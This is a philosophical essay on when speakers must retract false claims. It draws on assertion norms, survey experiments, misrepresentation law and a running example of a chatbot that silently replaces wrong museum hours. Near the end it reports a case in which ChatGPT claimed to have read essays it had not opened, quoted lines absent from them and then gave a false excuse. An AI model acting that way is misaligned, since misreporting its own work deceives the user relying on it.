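Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, question whether speakers must retract a claim just because it is false, and they start from the rules for making claims. In one example, Maria, a watch collector, believes that she owns a 1990 Rolex because her inventory wrongly lists one. In early experiments by John Turri, most people said that she should not tell a guest she has the watch, which suggested that people may assert only what is true. Later experimenters changed the wording and got the opposite result. In a study of more than 1,000 people in the United States, Germany and Japan, Kneer found that most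 participants approved of false claims for which the speaker had good evidence. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann also let participants answer that Maria had broken a rule inadvertently, and almost nobody did.

Kneer and Marsili conclude that Maria's claim failed without breaking a rule, much as a penalty kick can miss the goal without being a foul. Retracting the claim would then be appropriate, because it didn't do what assertions are for, but she wouldn't be obliged to retract it. Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, adds that it would be odd to hold people to a stricter standard for retracting claims than for making them.

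This argument moves too quickly from being justified in making a claim to being justified in standing by it. Maria had good evidence at dinner. If she opens the cabinet the next morning and finds no Rolex, she no longer has good evidence, so a rule that permits people to say what they have good reason to believe doesn't permit her to stand by her claim. The comparison with football also fails here, because a missed penalty is over once the ball has gone wide, whereas the guest may still be telling people about Maria's Rolex.

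Santos (2017), in *How to Dispel the Asymmetry Concerning Retraction*, gives a better reason for the duty to retract. Brandom describes asserting as making a sentence available for others to use in their own assertions. Santos infers that a speaker who doesn't retract a false claim leaves it available for others to use as if it were true. A speaker may therefore have to retract an assertion even if making it broke no rule. On this explanation, falsity matters largely because other people might rely on the claim.

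The two versions also differ on when the duty to retract begins. MacFarlane's 2005 commitment applies once someone has shown the claim to be untrue. The 2014 rule doesn't mention evidence, so on a literal reading Maria has to retract as soon as she has spoken, while she still has good reason to trust her inventory. The earlier version is easier to accept as a duty because people can act on it. Both versions require the museum chatbot to retract by its last turn, when it says itself that the museum is closed on Mondays.

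### An unmet challenge

A speaker can also lose the right to a claim that is true. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes the duty to defend a claim as part of a "default and challenge structure", in which people treat a speaker as entitled to a claim until someone has reason to question it. A speaker who then neither justifies nor withdraws the claim is still committed to it but no longer entitled to it, and others may stop relying on it.

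Challengers have responsibilities too. In the simplest case Brandom considers, someone challenges a claim by asserting something incompatible with it, and the speaker can then ask for the challenger's reasons. If challengers never had to give reasons, anyone could defeat any claim by repeating "How do you know?" after every answer.

A chatbot that follows this structure would not have to withdraw a claim just because the user contradicts it. The model that gave up London for Edinburgh could have given its evidence and asked for the user's. It would have had to withdraw its answer only if it couldn't defend it against a challenge that deserved a response.

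Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst included a similar duty in pragma-dialectics, their theory of how people can settle a disagreement by argument. One rule requires anyone who puts forward a standpoint to defend it when asked. Another requires them to retract the standpoint if the defense fails, and the other party to retract their doubts if it is conclusive. So if the museum user had asked where the opening hours came from and the chatbot had no source, it would have had to retract its claim about Mondays.

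Retraction that is too easy can also make argument impossible. Someone who drops a claim at the first objection, and picks it up again two turns later, can never lose an argument or help to settle one. In *The problem of retraction in critical discussion*, Krabbe (2001) therefore asks when an arguer may retract and what should follow. Charles Hamblin had introduced the idea of keeping a running store of each arguer's commitments. Krabbe argues against him that retraction need not disrupt a discussion and that reasonable discussion depends on it. Occasional retractions do little harm, but frequent ones, or the retraction of a claim on which the argument depends, can wreck the exchange.

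Krabbe wants retraction rules that vary with the kind of conversation and the kind of commitment. He distinguishes assertions from mere concessions, which are points that one party grants so that the other can argue from them. If someone withdraws a concession after the other party has built an argument on it, the whole argument may fail. He also distinguishes "light-side" commitments, which are in plain view, from "dark-side" ones, which the parties may discover only as they argue. He proposes a complex dialogue whose parts have different retraction rules. A user and a chatbot could do something similar, dropping suggestions freely while they compare towns and being much stricter about retracting facts once the user starts booking.

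These accounts do little for users who trust the chatbot and never object.

### Reliance

The law of misrepresentation protects people who rely on what they are told. In January 1934, a doctor named O'Flanagan told a prospective buyer that the medical practice for sale brought in about £2,000 a year. This was true at the time, but O'Flanagan then fell ill and patients went elsewhere. When the buyer signed the contract in May, the practice was taking in about £5 a week, and nobody had told the buyer. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), the English Court of Appeal allowed the buyer to undo the purchase.

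The court treated the statement about income as still influencing the buyer until the contract was signed. A seller who learns before then that such a statement is no longer true must tell the buyer or can't hold them to the deal.

The falsity rules would not have covered this case. O'Flanagan's statement that the practice was earning £2,000 a year was true in January and remained true of January, so there was no false assertion to retract. The buyer still needed to hear from O'Flanagan before spending money based on old information. Likewise, if the museum stops opening on Mondays after the chatbot's first answer, a user who plans to visit on a Monday needs to know.

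American law imposes a similar duty. Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, applies to business transactions. Before the deal is complete, each party must take reasonable care to disclose any later information that they know will make an earlier statement untrue or misleading, even if the statement was true, or they believed it, at the time. A party who made a false statement without expecting anyone to act on it must also correct it if they find out that the other party is about to rely on it in a transaction with them.

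That last provision fits a common situation with chatbots. A model mentions opening hours in passing while describing a town, and several turns later the user starts planning around them. The accuracy of the hours now matters more than when the model stated them, so a duty to retract that is based on reliance becomes stronger.

The legal duties are narrow and probably do not cover the museum conversation. They apply to deals between the speaker and the listener, but the museum user was buying a ticket from a railway company. They also depend on what the speaker knows, and they require disclosure, which is not quite the same as retraction. O'Flanagan would have met the duty by saying "The practice now takes about £5 a week", without saying anything like "I take that back", as long as the buyer understood that the January figure no longer held.

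The moral duty to retract can reach further than the legal one. Kukla calls retraction a central tool of repair for people who are bound to make mistakes. A speaker who corrects a claim before anyone acts on it can prevent the damage, which is better than repairing it. The moral principle also explains why some false claims seem to need no retraction. If nobody is relying on what Joey said about fish sticks at age ten, nobody benefits if Joey retracts it at twenty.

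### What people say in experiments

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about "tasty" and "might" appeal to what competent speakers would say, so experimenters have asked speakers directly. In most of these studies, participants read a short story and rated a statement about it from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

Joshua Knobe and Seth Yalcin published an influential experiment in 2014, with 159 participants in the United States. In the story, Sally reviews all her information and concludes that there is no way to know for sure whether Joe is in Boston. She then says either "Joe is in Boston" or "Joe might be in Boston." George gets an email from Joe and tells her that Joe is in Berkeley. Each participant read one version and rated either whether Sally's statement was false or whether it would be appropriate for her to take it back. For the plain claim, both ratings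 were about 6 or higher. For the "might" claim, participants tended to agree that a retraction would be appropriate (about 5.5), although they didn't think Sally had said anything false (about 3).

Because a retraction may be appropriate without being required, Kneer repeated the "might" version with 159 new participants. Half rated their agreement that it would be "appropriate" for Sally to take back her statement, and the other half that she was "required" to do so. Agreement averaged 5.75 for "appropriate" but only 3.41 for "required".

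Marques also tested the word "required" for plain claims. The first of two experiments used the Boston story with 203 participants in the United States. The second moved the story to Barcelona and asked 334 people at a Spanish university, mostly students and academics, about falsity, appropriate retraction or required retraction. The Spanish participants tended to agree that the speaker was required to retract the plain claim. Their average rating was 5.42 for that claim and 2.91 for the "might" claim.

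Kneer's taste studies, published in 2021, used a story in which John says at age five that fish sticks are delicious. Twenty years later he no longer likes them, and his sister tells him that he is required to take back what he said. Participants' agreement with her averaged 2.77, and it averaged 2.34 in a parallel story about whether building sandcastles is fun. In one version of the story in a further experiment, John had never liked fish sticks, so his claim was false when he made it. Agreement that he had to retract averaged 4.25 in that version, compared with 2.05 when his tastes had changed.

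| Experiment | Claim | False | Appropriate to retract | Required to retract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Yalcin, US | Joe is in Boston | about 6 | above 6 | not asked |
| Knobe and Yalcin, US | Joe might be in Boston | about 3 | about 5.5 | not asked |
| Kneer, US | Joe might be in Boston | not asked | 5.75 | 3.41 |
| Marques, US | Joe might be in Boston | 3.49 | not asked | 3.26 |
| Marques, Spain | José might be in Barcelona | 2.17 | 4.43 | 2.91 |
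| Marques, Spain | José is in Barcelona | 6.19 | 5.89 | 5.42 |
| Kneer's taste studies | Fish sticks are delicious (John's tastes changed) | 2.24 | not asked | 2.77 |
| Kneer's taste studies | Building sandcastles is fun (John's tastes changed) | 2.21 | not asked | 2.34 |
| Kneer's taste studies | Fish sticks are delicious (John never liked them) | 5.96 | not asked | 4.25 |

The American participants in Marques's first experiment agreed significantly more that the plain claim "Joe is in Boston" was false than that Sally was required to take it back. Marques had not expected this and offers no explanation. "Required" may sound too strong for a remark between friends about where somebody is.

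Bob Beddor and Andy Egan try to accommodate the results with a flexible version of relativism, on which people can judge an old claim from either their own position or the speaker's. Kneer and Marsili object that this makes it hard to see what result could count against relativism.

Knobe and Yalcin suggest that speakers retract a claim to stop it from shaping the rest of the conversation, whether or not it was false. This would explain why a speaker could sensibly take back a "might" claim that was true when she made it. Kneer finds the explanation plausible and borrows an example from Justin Khoo to show that people also reject true statements. If someone says that Jim ate some of the cookies, a friend can answer, "No, he ate all of them." Jim did eat some, but the statement suggests that he left the rest.

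### Public claims

Most of these stories involve low-stakes private conversations. Two Spanish studies published together in 2023 compared private claims with public ones. In one story, a former professional basketball player criticizes Luka Dončić, a newly drafted player, either on prime-time television or at a friend's house. The criticism is either evaluative (Dončić is a lousy player) or more descriptive (he moves sideways more slowly than most players in the league, which will keep him from the top). Dončić then becomes a star. Participants rated whether the speaker should retract.

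The first study had 69 undergraduate participants and an average rating of 4.74 across all versions. The second had 361 participants from the general population and an average of 4.99. In both studies, people were more inclined to say that the speaker should retract a public claim than a private one. The effect was small, and the first study had too few participants to detect it reliably, but the second confirmed it. When asked directly what makes a retraction mandatory, participants in the second study rated the importance of a public setting at 5.90 out of 7 and a private setting at 3.95.

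Kneer and Marsili doubt that these results count against their view that retraction is appropriate but not required. They point out that "lousy" is not a word for personal taste like "tasty", and that participants may have been applying a moral rule against disparaging a very capable athlete in public. In the second study, people favored retraction more for evaluative claims than for descriptive ones, which fits this explanation. But the public setting also raised the ratings for descriptive claims. People may think it unkind to say on television that a player is slow, and the moral rule can explain this increase only if they do.

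Another reason for caution is that the question was whether the speaker "should" retract, which is weaker than whether the speaker is required to. The researchers also warn that participants may have confused retracting with apologizing, since the two words often occur together in both Spanish and English. Someone who thinks a television pundit owes Dončić an apology could give a high rating without caring whether the pundit formally withdraws the claim.

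### From fish sticks to opening hours

Most of the claims that people check chatbots on are closer to "The museum is open on Mondays" than to "Fish sticks are delicious," although chatbots also recommend restaurants and say what might be wrong with a car. The taste and "might" results provide little evidence about claims like the museum one, because participants mostly thought that John and Sally had said nothing false. Their answers show that people don't demand the retraction of a claim they regard as true, but not what people demand when a claim is false.

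This is also a problem for Kneer and Marsili's broader conclusion that falsity doesn't demand retraction. Only two averages in the table's required-retraction column are for claims that participants judged false, and they are the two highest, 5.42 for the man who wasn't in Barcelona and 4.25 for the boy who never liked fish sticks. The second is barely above the midpoint, but it concerns a child's remark about food from twenty years earlier.

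The Barcelona figure is also hard to interpret, because the speaker in that story has just concluded that there is no way to know where José is, and then states flatly that he is in Barcelona. Participants may have wanted a retraction partly because the speaker overstated their knowledge, and not only because the claim was false. To separate the two faults, an experiment would need a speaker who has good evidence for a plain claim that turns out to be false, as Maria did with her inventory.

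The results for "might" are more useful when a chatbot hedges. If it says "The museum might be open on Mondays, but check before you go" and later finds out that the museum is closed, most people would probably think a retraction appropriate but not required, because the user had been told to check. But if the user then says, "Great, I'll buy a ticket for Monday," the chatbot has a reason to speak up whether or not the hedged claim was false.

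The Boston and Barcelona stories leave out that reason because the listener discovers the truth and tells the speaker. A retraction would give the listener no new information and prevent no harm. But in the museum conversation, the chatbot supplies the correction, and the user may still be relying on its first answer. A test closer to the museum case would have Sally receive the email while George, who still believes her, buys a ticket to Boston.

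## Whether silently replacing a claim breaks a commitment

In the example from Bussière-Caraes and colleagues, Shannon announced that Albert should arrive in fifteen minutes. She then learned from a text that he was held up. Everyone else was still relying on her announcement, but she mentioned the delay only when someone asked, an hour later.

Shannon may have had good reason to say fifteen minutes. The problem began when Albert's text arrived, because she then knew the claim was wrong and let the others keep believing it. In another version of the conversation, Raymond hears the original claim and offers to set the table. If he did the same here, he would be getting ready for a guest Shannon already knew was late.

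Bussière-Caraes and colleagues explain the damage to Shannon's credibility by citing Brandom's comparison with the boy who cried wolf, whose cries people eventually stop treating as warnings. They also use Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory of politeness, in which "face" is the public self-image that everyone wants to maintain. A blatantly uncooperative speaker threatens the listener's face by showing no regard for what the listener wants.

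All this explains why silence is bad for Shannon's reputation, but it doesn't establish that she broke a commitment. People can lose trust in someone who hasn't broken one, such as a weather forecaster who is honestly wrong every day.

### The case for a breach

To set aside whether commitments bind a chatbot, suppose that a human clerk at the town's tourist office has the museum conversation with a visitor by text message. The clerk first writes that the museum is open on Mondays and later writes, "Since the museum is closed on Mondays, go on Tuesday." The argument that the clerk has broken a commitment starts from how long commitments last.

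In *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, Shapiro (2018) defends a theory based on Brandom's. On this theory, a speaker must answer challenges to a claim, and other people may rely on it, until the speaker retracts it, even if the speaker has privately stopped believing it. Kukla similarly holds that the commitments a speech act creates generally last until the people they affect recognize that they have ended. After reading Albert's text, Shannon no longer believed that he would arrive soon, but Raymond was still entitled to tell the next guest, "Albert will be here soon, Shannon said so."

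So when the clerk writes that the museum is closed, the clerk takes on a second commitment while the first is still in force. On Brandom's view, a speaker who is committed to a claim isn't entitled to any claim incompatible with it, so the clerk is entitled to neither answer, even though one is true. Normally the visitor could tell a friend that the museum is closed on Mondays and name the clerk as the source if the friend doubted it, but here the clerk has no entitlement to pass on.

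If the chatbot doesn't openly retract the earlier claim, the visitor also has to notice the conflict without help, decide which answer to drop, and work out what depended on it.

Caponetto holds that every speech act commits the speaker to behave consistently with it afterward. Someone who advises a friend to do something and then reproaches the friend for doing it has committed "a breach of commitment". The clerk's inconsistency is milder but seems to be of the same kind. Caponetto adds that such behavior makes the original speech act defective without canceling it, so the clerk would still have to answer for the first claim.

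The argument needs that premise. Someone who promises to attend two different dinners at eight on Saturday can't keep both promises, but has broken neither by Friday. Similarly, the clerk would have to give up one answer if the visitor asked for reasons for both, but the visitor hasn't asked. Peirce's account of assertion as liability leads to much the same result. The two answers can't both be true, so the clerk must be liable for one of them, but the penalty is for having said something false, not for keeping quiet about it.

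The person with two dinner invitations has a duty to notify one of the hosts before Saturday. The clerk may also have a duty to give notice, whether or not the clerk has broken a commitment.

The replies to the argument can lead to different conclusions depending on what the visitor has done. In one version of the conversation, the visitor has bought nothing and notices that the two messages on the screen conflict. In the other, the visitor bought a nonrefundable ticket for Monday soon after the first answer.

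### Whether the new answer takes back the old one

The clerk never holds two incompatible commitments if saying "closed" already retracts "open". Egan (2023), in *Assertion, Retraction, and Communication*, distinguishes two views of retraction. Reductionists think people always retract by performing some more familiar speech act, such as asserting the opposite, criticizing the earlier speech act or apologizing for it. On the other view, retraction is *sui generis*, a separate kind of speech act.

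Anyone who takes the second view has to explain what sets retraction apart. Egan doubts that a rule about when speakers may or must retract is a good starting point. People who recognize a speech act that follows such a rule learn that the rule's condition holds. For example, if the rule for assertion is to say only what is true, a listener who trusts the clerk learns that the museum is closed. A retraction explained this way would also only add information, which would make it too much like another assertion. As Egan put it in an earlier version of the talk, *Norms and Effects for Assertion and Retraction*, "Doesn't look like taking back. Looks like just adding more." Egan finds it easier to start from what a retraction does, which is to undo the effect of the earlier speech act.

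Sometimes a speaker plainly cancels an earlier claim just by contradicting it. Vermaire (2020), in *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, imagines a traveler who says that a flight leaves from gate A-13, looks at the boarding pass again and says, "Oh: It leaves from A-31!" Vermaire thinks that the second sentence both cancels the first and replaces it. Under the account in *Relativism and Retraction*, which requires a marker such as "I was wrong", this might not be a retraction. That requirement seems too strict, since nobody would still hold the traveler to gate A-13.

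The example doesn't require reductionism, because one sentence can perform two speech acts. Someone who thinks that retraction is its own kind of act can still accept that the traveler retracted the earlier claim by naming the right gate. The classification therefore matters less to the clerk's case than whether the listener can tell that the speaker is withdrawing something. The traveler's two sentences come seconds apart and answer the same question, and "Oh" signals a discovery, whereas the clerk's two answers are seven turns apart and "since" suggests that the information isn't new.

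Egan proposes that an assertion places a lasting constraint on what the conversation may take for granted. If two people merely assume that the museum is open and one of them says that it's closed, they have to make an annoying revision. If one of them had earlier *asserted* that it was open, the new assertion causes what Egan calls a conversational crisis, because no way of continuing satisfies both constraints.

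Some constraints, however, can lapse without an announcement. If someone says your keys may or may not be on the dresser, then looks and reports that they are there, the first remark needs no retraction. A claim may also need no retraction once everyone present can see that it is false. A clerk standing with the visitor in front of a locked door and a sign saying "Closed Mondays" could probably skip the retraction. In Shannon's case, Albert's absence partly removes the need for a retraction, because by the time she mentions his text, everyone can see that he didn't arrive in fifteen minutes.

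This reply is at most a partial defence of the clerk. A visitor who notices the conflict will probably guess that the clerk has changed their mind, since people usually mean the later of two statements to count. The last message might then pass as a clumsy retraction, but the visitor can't rule out that the clerk was right the first time and made a mistake the second time. Whether the message counts as a retraction also makes little difference to the visitor with the ticket, because a retraction ends a commitment only from then on, and the visitor bought the ticket while the commitment was still in force.

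### Waiting for a challenge

A second reply is that the clerk owes nothing until somebody objects. This follows from the view that speakers are entitled to their claims by default and have to defend them only when challenged.

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, an earlier version of the 2001 paper, says that arguers must deal with inconsistencies "once they have been pointed out". In Hamblin's formal system, one party can say "Resolve" and name a claim, which obliges the other to give up either that claim or its opposite. In Krabbe's illustration, a speaker says, "No, I never answer a question," and then agrees that this was an answer to a question. The speaker retreats to "Well, sometimes" only when the other party points out the conflict. Shapiro suggests counting such moves as "Socratic" challenges, which a speaker can meet by retracting one of the conflicting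 claims.

If inconsistency alone broke a commitment, most people would be in breach most of the time, because almost everyone has said things that conflict in ways they haven't noticed. This is a good reason to wait for a challenge before judging a commitment broken. Brandom holds that speakers are committed even to consequences of their claims that they have never thought of, but Shapiro points out that these commitments needn't bring a duty to answer challenges.

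The reply works well for a visitor who notices the conflict and can write, "Earlier you said it was open on Mondays." The clerk then has to choose between the two answers. Ignoring the message would break a commitment on any of these accounts, but until the visitor sends it, the clerk has not failed to do anything the visitor asked.

It works badly for the visitor with the ticket. Until the clerk's last message arrives, the screen shows only one answer, so the visitor has no inconsistency to point out. If the clerk learned the correct hours earlier in the conversation, only the clerk could have prevented the purchase. The same was true of Shannon and Albert's text.

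The reply also covers only one of the two commitments a speaker makes by asserting something, the commitment to give reasons when asked. The speaker also lets others rely on the claim, and they may do so without ever intending to ask about it. And if speakers had to retract a claim only when the listener noticed a conflict, they could avoid retracting by hiding the conflict, for instance behind the word "since".

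### What an open withdrawal costs

Even a speaker who sees the conflict may have reasons not to mention it. According to Bussière-Caraes and colleagues, retracting a claim protects speakers from losing face later, when others find out that it was wrong, but it also means conceding a point and leaves part of the conversation unsettled. The more that depends on the claim, the more likely the audience is to resist the retraction. The researchers conclude that speakers have to weigh these risks case by case.

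Retracting a claim can also undo arguments that depend on it. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter argues that the skating weather will last because John says that the almanac says so. The argument needs both John and the almanac to be reliable. When Peter gives up on the almanac, John's trustworthiness therefore drops out of the argument too, along with anything Peter may have said to support it.

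Krabbe wants retraction to carry some penalty, because concessions that people could withdraw freely would be nearly useless to anyone building an argument. Shapiro makes the related point that others may stop accepting the word of speakers who assert things lightly and take them back whenever someone objects. Kukla warns that too many retractions of any kind erode trust. A speaker who solemnly withdrew every small slip would be tiresome and might seem unreliable.

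Kukla adds that people can change their minds without retracting anything. In another of Krabbe's dialogues, Olga asks Peter why the skating weather should last. He says that the almanac predicts it, and she answers, "OK. We may count on it." Krabbe calls this a retraction of doubt. Kukla replies that Peter has simply answered her question and the conversation has moved on.

*Relativism and Retraction* discusses a similar example from Diana Raffman. Sally says that Joe might be in China, and George tells her that he doesn't have his visa yet. She answers, "Oh, I didn't realize that. Then certainly he can't be in China." This is a perfectly good reply, although Sally doesn't retract her earlier claim. She doesn't abandon it silently either, because she lets George know that she has learned something and changed her view. The clerk could do the same by saying, "Oh, I've just seen that it's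 closed on Mondays."

If the visitor has bought nothing, saying "Sorry, I was wrong about Mondays" would take the clerk a few words and be a little embarrassing. If the clerk leaves it out, the visitor has to sort out the conflict, knowing less than the clerk about how the mistake arose.

If the visitor has bought a ticket, admitting the mistake becomes more awkward for the clerk, who may have to help with an exchange or face a demand for the money. But the visitor also has more need to know, and a burden that grows with the harm done is a poor excuse for silence. The reply works better for trivial matters. A clerk who suggests soup for lunch and later suggests sandwiches needn't explicitly withdraw the first suggestion.

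Even a prompt and open withdrawal can come too late to spare the listener all inconvenience. In another example, Shannon proposes fish for dinner and later says, "Oh, scratch that, I am more feeling like beef." Raymond answers that he has already started the fish. Vermaire imagines a speaker who tells a friend that a local store will give free hats to its first ten customers the next day. The friend camps outside the store, but late that night the speaker realizes that the date may be wrong and phones to say so. Vermaire thinks that this call may well retract the claim, but that the friend can still reasonably be indignant. The call does at least let the friend go home to bed. Similarly, the clerk can't undo the ticket purchase but can give the visitor more time to try to exchange it.

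### Three possible verdicts

Philosophers who agree on the facts could therefore still judge the clerk's silence in different ways.

| Verdict | What it assumes | The visitor who sees the conflict | The visitor who has bought a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk broke a commitment | Asserting commits speakers to act consistently until they withdraw the claim, and the last message doesn't withdraw it | A breach that does little harm | A breach, with the cost of the ticket as part of the harm |
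| The clerk failed in a duty to inform | Speakers may drop a claim, but must tell people who are relying on it | The clerk has met the duty if the message makes the correct hours clear | The clerk has failed if they knew earlier and said nothing, or if the message doesn't make clear that the Monday plan is off |
| The clerk was merely untidy | Only an unmet challenge breaks a commitment, or the last message is itself a retraction | The clerk owes nothing more unless the visitor objects | The clerk is answerable for the false answer, but not for the silence |

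The duty to inform fits the examples best. It explains why the traveler at the airport has done nothing wrong, since the listener now knows the right gate, and why the clerk can drop the soup without comment. It also explains why Shannon has done something wrong, since she withheld news that the others needed.

Another version of the clerk's message helps separate this verdict from the charge of breach. Suppose the clerk writes, "The museum is closed on Mondays, so you need to change your ticket." This still doesn't mention the first answer, so anyone who thinks that only an open withdrawal can end the commitment has to call it a breach too. But the visitor now knows what to do and has little reason to complain that the clerk didn't say "I was wrong". An apology would be polite, and an explanation would help the visitor decide whether to trust the new hours. In the English case of the doctor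 who was selling a medical practice, the law also required disclosure but not a formal retraction.

The charge of breach is more convincing in arguments. Suppose that in a debate over the town's budget, one speaker says that the museum makes a profit, and an opponent builds a case on that. If the first speaker later says, "Since the museum loses money, we should close it," the opponent already has the correct figure, or can easily find it, so a duty to inform doesn't explain the complaint. The opponent has lost a premise that the first speaker had accepted. Krabbe describes the harm in such cases as a change in the commitments that an opponent "thought he could count upon". An open withdrawal would at least let the opponent claim the point.

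Once people have acted on a claim, it is hard to maintain that silently replacing it is merely untidy. That judgment depends on the listener being able either to object in time or to tell that the speaker has withdrawn something. The listener at the airport could do both, but Raymond could do neither while he was setting the table.

### Canceling an assurance but not the evidence

Vermaire raises a problem for the assurance view of testimony that also illustrates the difference between withdrawing a claim and informing the listener. On this view, which Vermaire attributes to Angus Ross and Richard Moran, people are justified in believing what someone tells them because the speaker has taken responsibility for its truth. A speaker who retracts gives up that responsibility, so if the view is right, the listener should lose that justification.

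Vermaire's counterexample is the case of Zane, the scientist who took back a statement about a paint factory to get a job with the company. Athavi, a former colleague, believed the original statement and knows exactly why Zane withdrew it. His retraction leaves the evidence intact, so her belief is as justified as before, but she no longer has his assurance and can't hold him to the claim. If new evidence showed that fertilizer had killed the fish, she wouldn't think it refuted him, since he had already taken the claim back.

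Vermaire thinks the retraction gave Athavi no new reason to replace the old one. Zane's wish for the job fully explains why he retracted, so she learns nothing from the retraction about what happened in the lake. She still believes the claim because a competent scientist investigated the deaths and reported the result.

Vermaire admits that speakers like Zane, who retract for reasons unrelated to the truth, are unusual. But the case shows that retractions and corrections have different effects. Suppose the clerk writes only, "I take back what I said about Mondays." This cancels the assurance, so the visitor can no longer hold the clerk to the first answer. But the visitor still has some evidence that the museum is open on Mondays, because a clerk at the tourist office said so and hasn't explained what was wrong with that answer.

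Now suppose the clerk writes, "The museum's website says it is closed on Mondays." This doesn't mention the assurance, but it gives the visitor a strong reason to stop believing it. If the visitor could have only one of the two messages, the second would be more useful, though the visitor would learn more from the first about what the clerk still stands by.

The clerk's actual message is worse than either of them. The visitor's only reason to doubt the first answer is the clerk's word, and the first answer rests on the clerk's word too. A visitor who notices this may decide that the clerk doesn't know the hours. The clerk could solve this by saying "I was wrong about Mondays. I was looking at the summer hours," which withdraws the first answer and explains why it was poor evidence.

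### What people do with corrected information

Vermaire's argument concerns what people may reasonably go on believing. Psychologists have found that, in practice, false information often continues to affect people's reasoning after they have read and understood a correction. They call this the continued influence effect.

In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, but a later one said the closet had been empty. When participants answered questions about the fire, such as what could have caused the explosions, many still referred to the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less often if the correction came with another explanation for the fire, such as arson.

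On average, though, misinformation seems to have only a small influence after it is corrected. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. Corrections did not entirely remove the influence of the false information, but the remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, where 0 means no effect and −1 is the strongest possible.

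Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false information, so the clerk, who made the mistake, is in a good position to correct it. But corrections worked less well after a delay, when the false information had been repeated, or when it had come from a credible source. The clerk's correction comes seven turns late, and a tourist office is a credible source of opening hours.

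A further experiment comes close to comparing open withdrawal with silent replacement. In *Reminders and Repetition of Misinformation* (2017), Ullrich Ecker, Joshua Hogan and Stephan Lewandowsky had people read fictional news reports, some of which later corrected an earlier detail. Some corrections gave only the new information, while others explicitly repeated the old claim and said that it was wrong. Corrections that repeated the claim reduced its influence more than those that avoided it, despite earlier worries that repetition would make a false claim more familiar and so more believable.

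The comparison with the clerk is imperfect because the participants read news reports rather than talking with someone who took back their own words. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of saying "I retract" from the effect of mentioning the old claim. But it suggests that "I told you the museum was open on Mondays, but it's closed" would correct the visitor's belief more effectively than "it's closed on Mondays".

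## Whether a chatbot's claims can be retracted, and by whom

Unlike a clerk at a tourist office, a chatbot may not be able to make commitments, in which case it may have nothing to retract.

In *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, Ball argues that people can retract assertions only because asserting creates commitments. A retraction doesn't erase the claim itself, so it must end something that the claim began, which Ball takes to be the speaker's commitment to the claim's truth. If the museum chatbot took on no commitment when it said "open on Mondays", it has no commitment to end by saying "I take that back".

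Chatbots can still produce the words of a retraction fluently. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) describes a 2025 case in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called the first essay "stunning" without having retrieved the text. When Guinzburg later asked whether it was really reading the essays, it answered that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that weren't in them. When she challenged it again, it wrote that it owed her an honest response, and said it could usually read posts on Medium but had failed to open one on Substack. But it hadn't read the Medium essays either.

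A false explanation doesn't prove that nothing was retracted. Caponetto thinks the tech mogul who claimed to have been wrong about women programmers did make a retraction that took effect, even though the mogul's explanation was also false. That case differs from a chatbot's in that nobody doubts the mogul had asserted something.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the form of an apology simply because they echo what people say. An earlier version, *Bullshit chatbot apologies*, draws on what it takes to be a moral agent and a linguistic one. Only the linguistic argument clearly carries over to retraction. A sincere apology expresses remorse, but a speaker can retract a claim without any, as when Tom has said he will come to dinner and takes it back because his car has broken down. A chatbot that can't be sorry might therefore still be able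 to retract a claim, but if it can't perform speech acts at all, it can neither apologize nor retract.

### Whether the first answer was an assertion

A speaker can retract only an act that took effect, so much depends on whether the chatbot's first answer was an assertion.

In an example from *The Polite Liar* (2025), a model with no access to a calendar states, "The meeting is at 3 PM." The paper holds that the model thereby asserts something and presents itself as being in a position to know it, although it has no justification. If this is right, the museum chatbot can retract its first answer, as the clerk can. Silently replacing that answer would be the same fault as it would be for the clerk, whether a breach of commitment or a failure to inform. This is so even without justification, because an unjustified assertion still binds the speaker, as a lie does.

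Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a chatbot can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think that models trained for accuracy may meet the first requirement but not the second. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do notice how reliable a chatbot is, and developers use human ratings to adjust its behavior. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so a loss of credibility can't hurt them. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough presses but isn't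 punished by them. Gubelmann likewise denies that language models can perform speech acts, because they lack intentions and interests of their own.

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, a chatbot that says "I was wrong about Mondays" has no commitment to retract, just as a fake police officer has no binding order to retract. "Annulment" would be a more accurate term. A chatbot that silently replaced its earlier claim would break no commitment either, and would be more like a thermometer that shows 18 degrees and then 23 in a room whose temperature hasn't changed.

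Williams and Bayne think this goes too far. They point out that chatbots, unlike thermometers, defend their claims when challenged, explain them, and often withdraw them when someone shows that they lack support. They also cite experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who made two language models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by altering the models' internal activity. This suggests that the models have states that work somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne therefore call chatbots proto-asserters, meaning that they have some of the features of asserters or have them only in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "Zoo!" when asked about the day.

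They don't discuss what a proto-asserter does when it takes something back, but the toddler example suggests an answer. If the child later changes the answer to "Park!", a parent won't accuse the child of breaking a commitment, but may well ask which it was. Similarly, silently replacing a claim would be a partial fault in a chatbot, and more serious the closer the chatbot comes to full assertion. This seems a fair description of chatbots, but it doesn't much help a user who is deciding whether to buy a nonrefundable ticket and must either rely on the answer or not.

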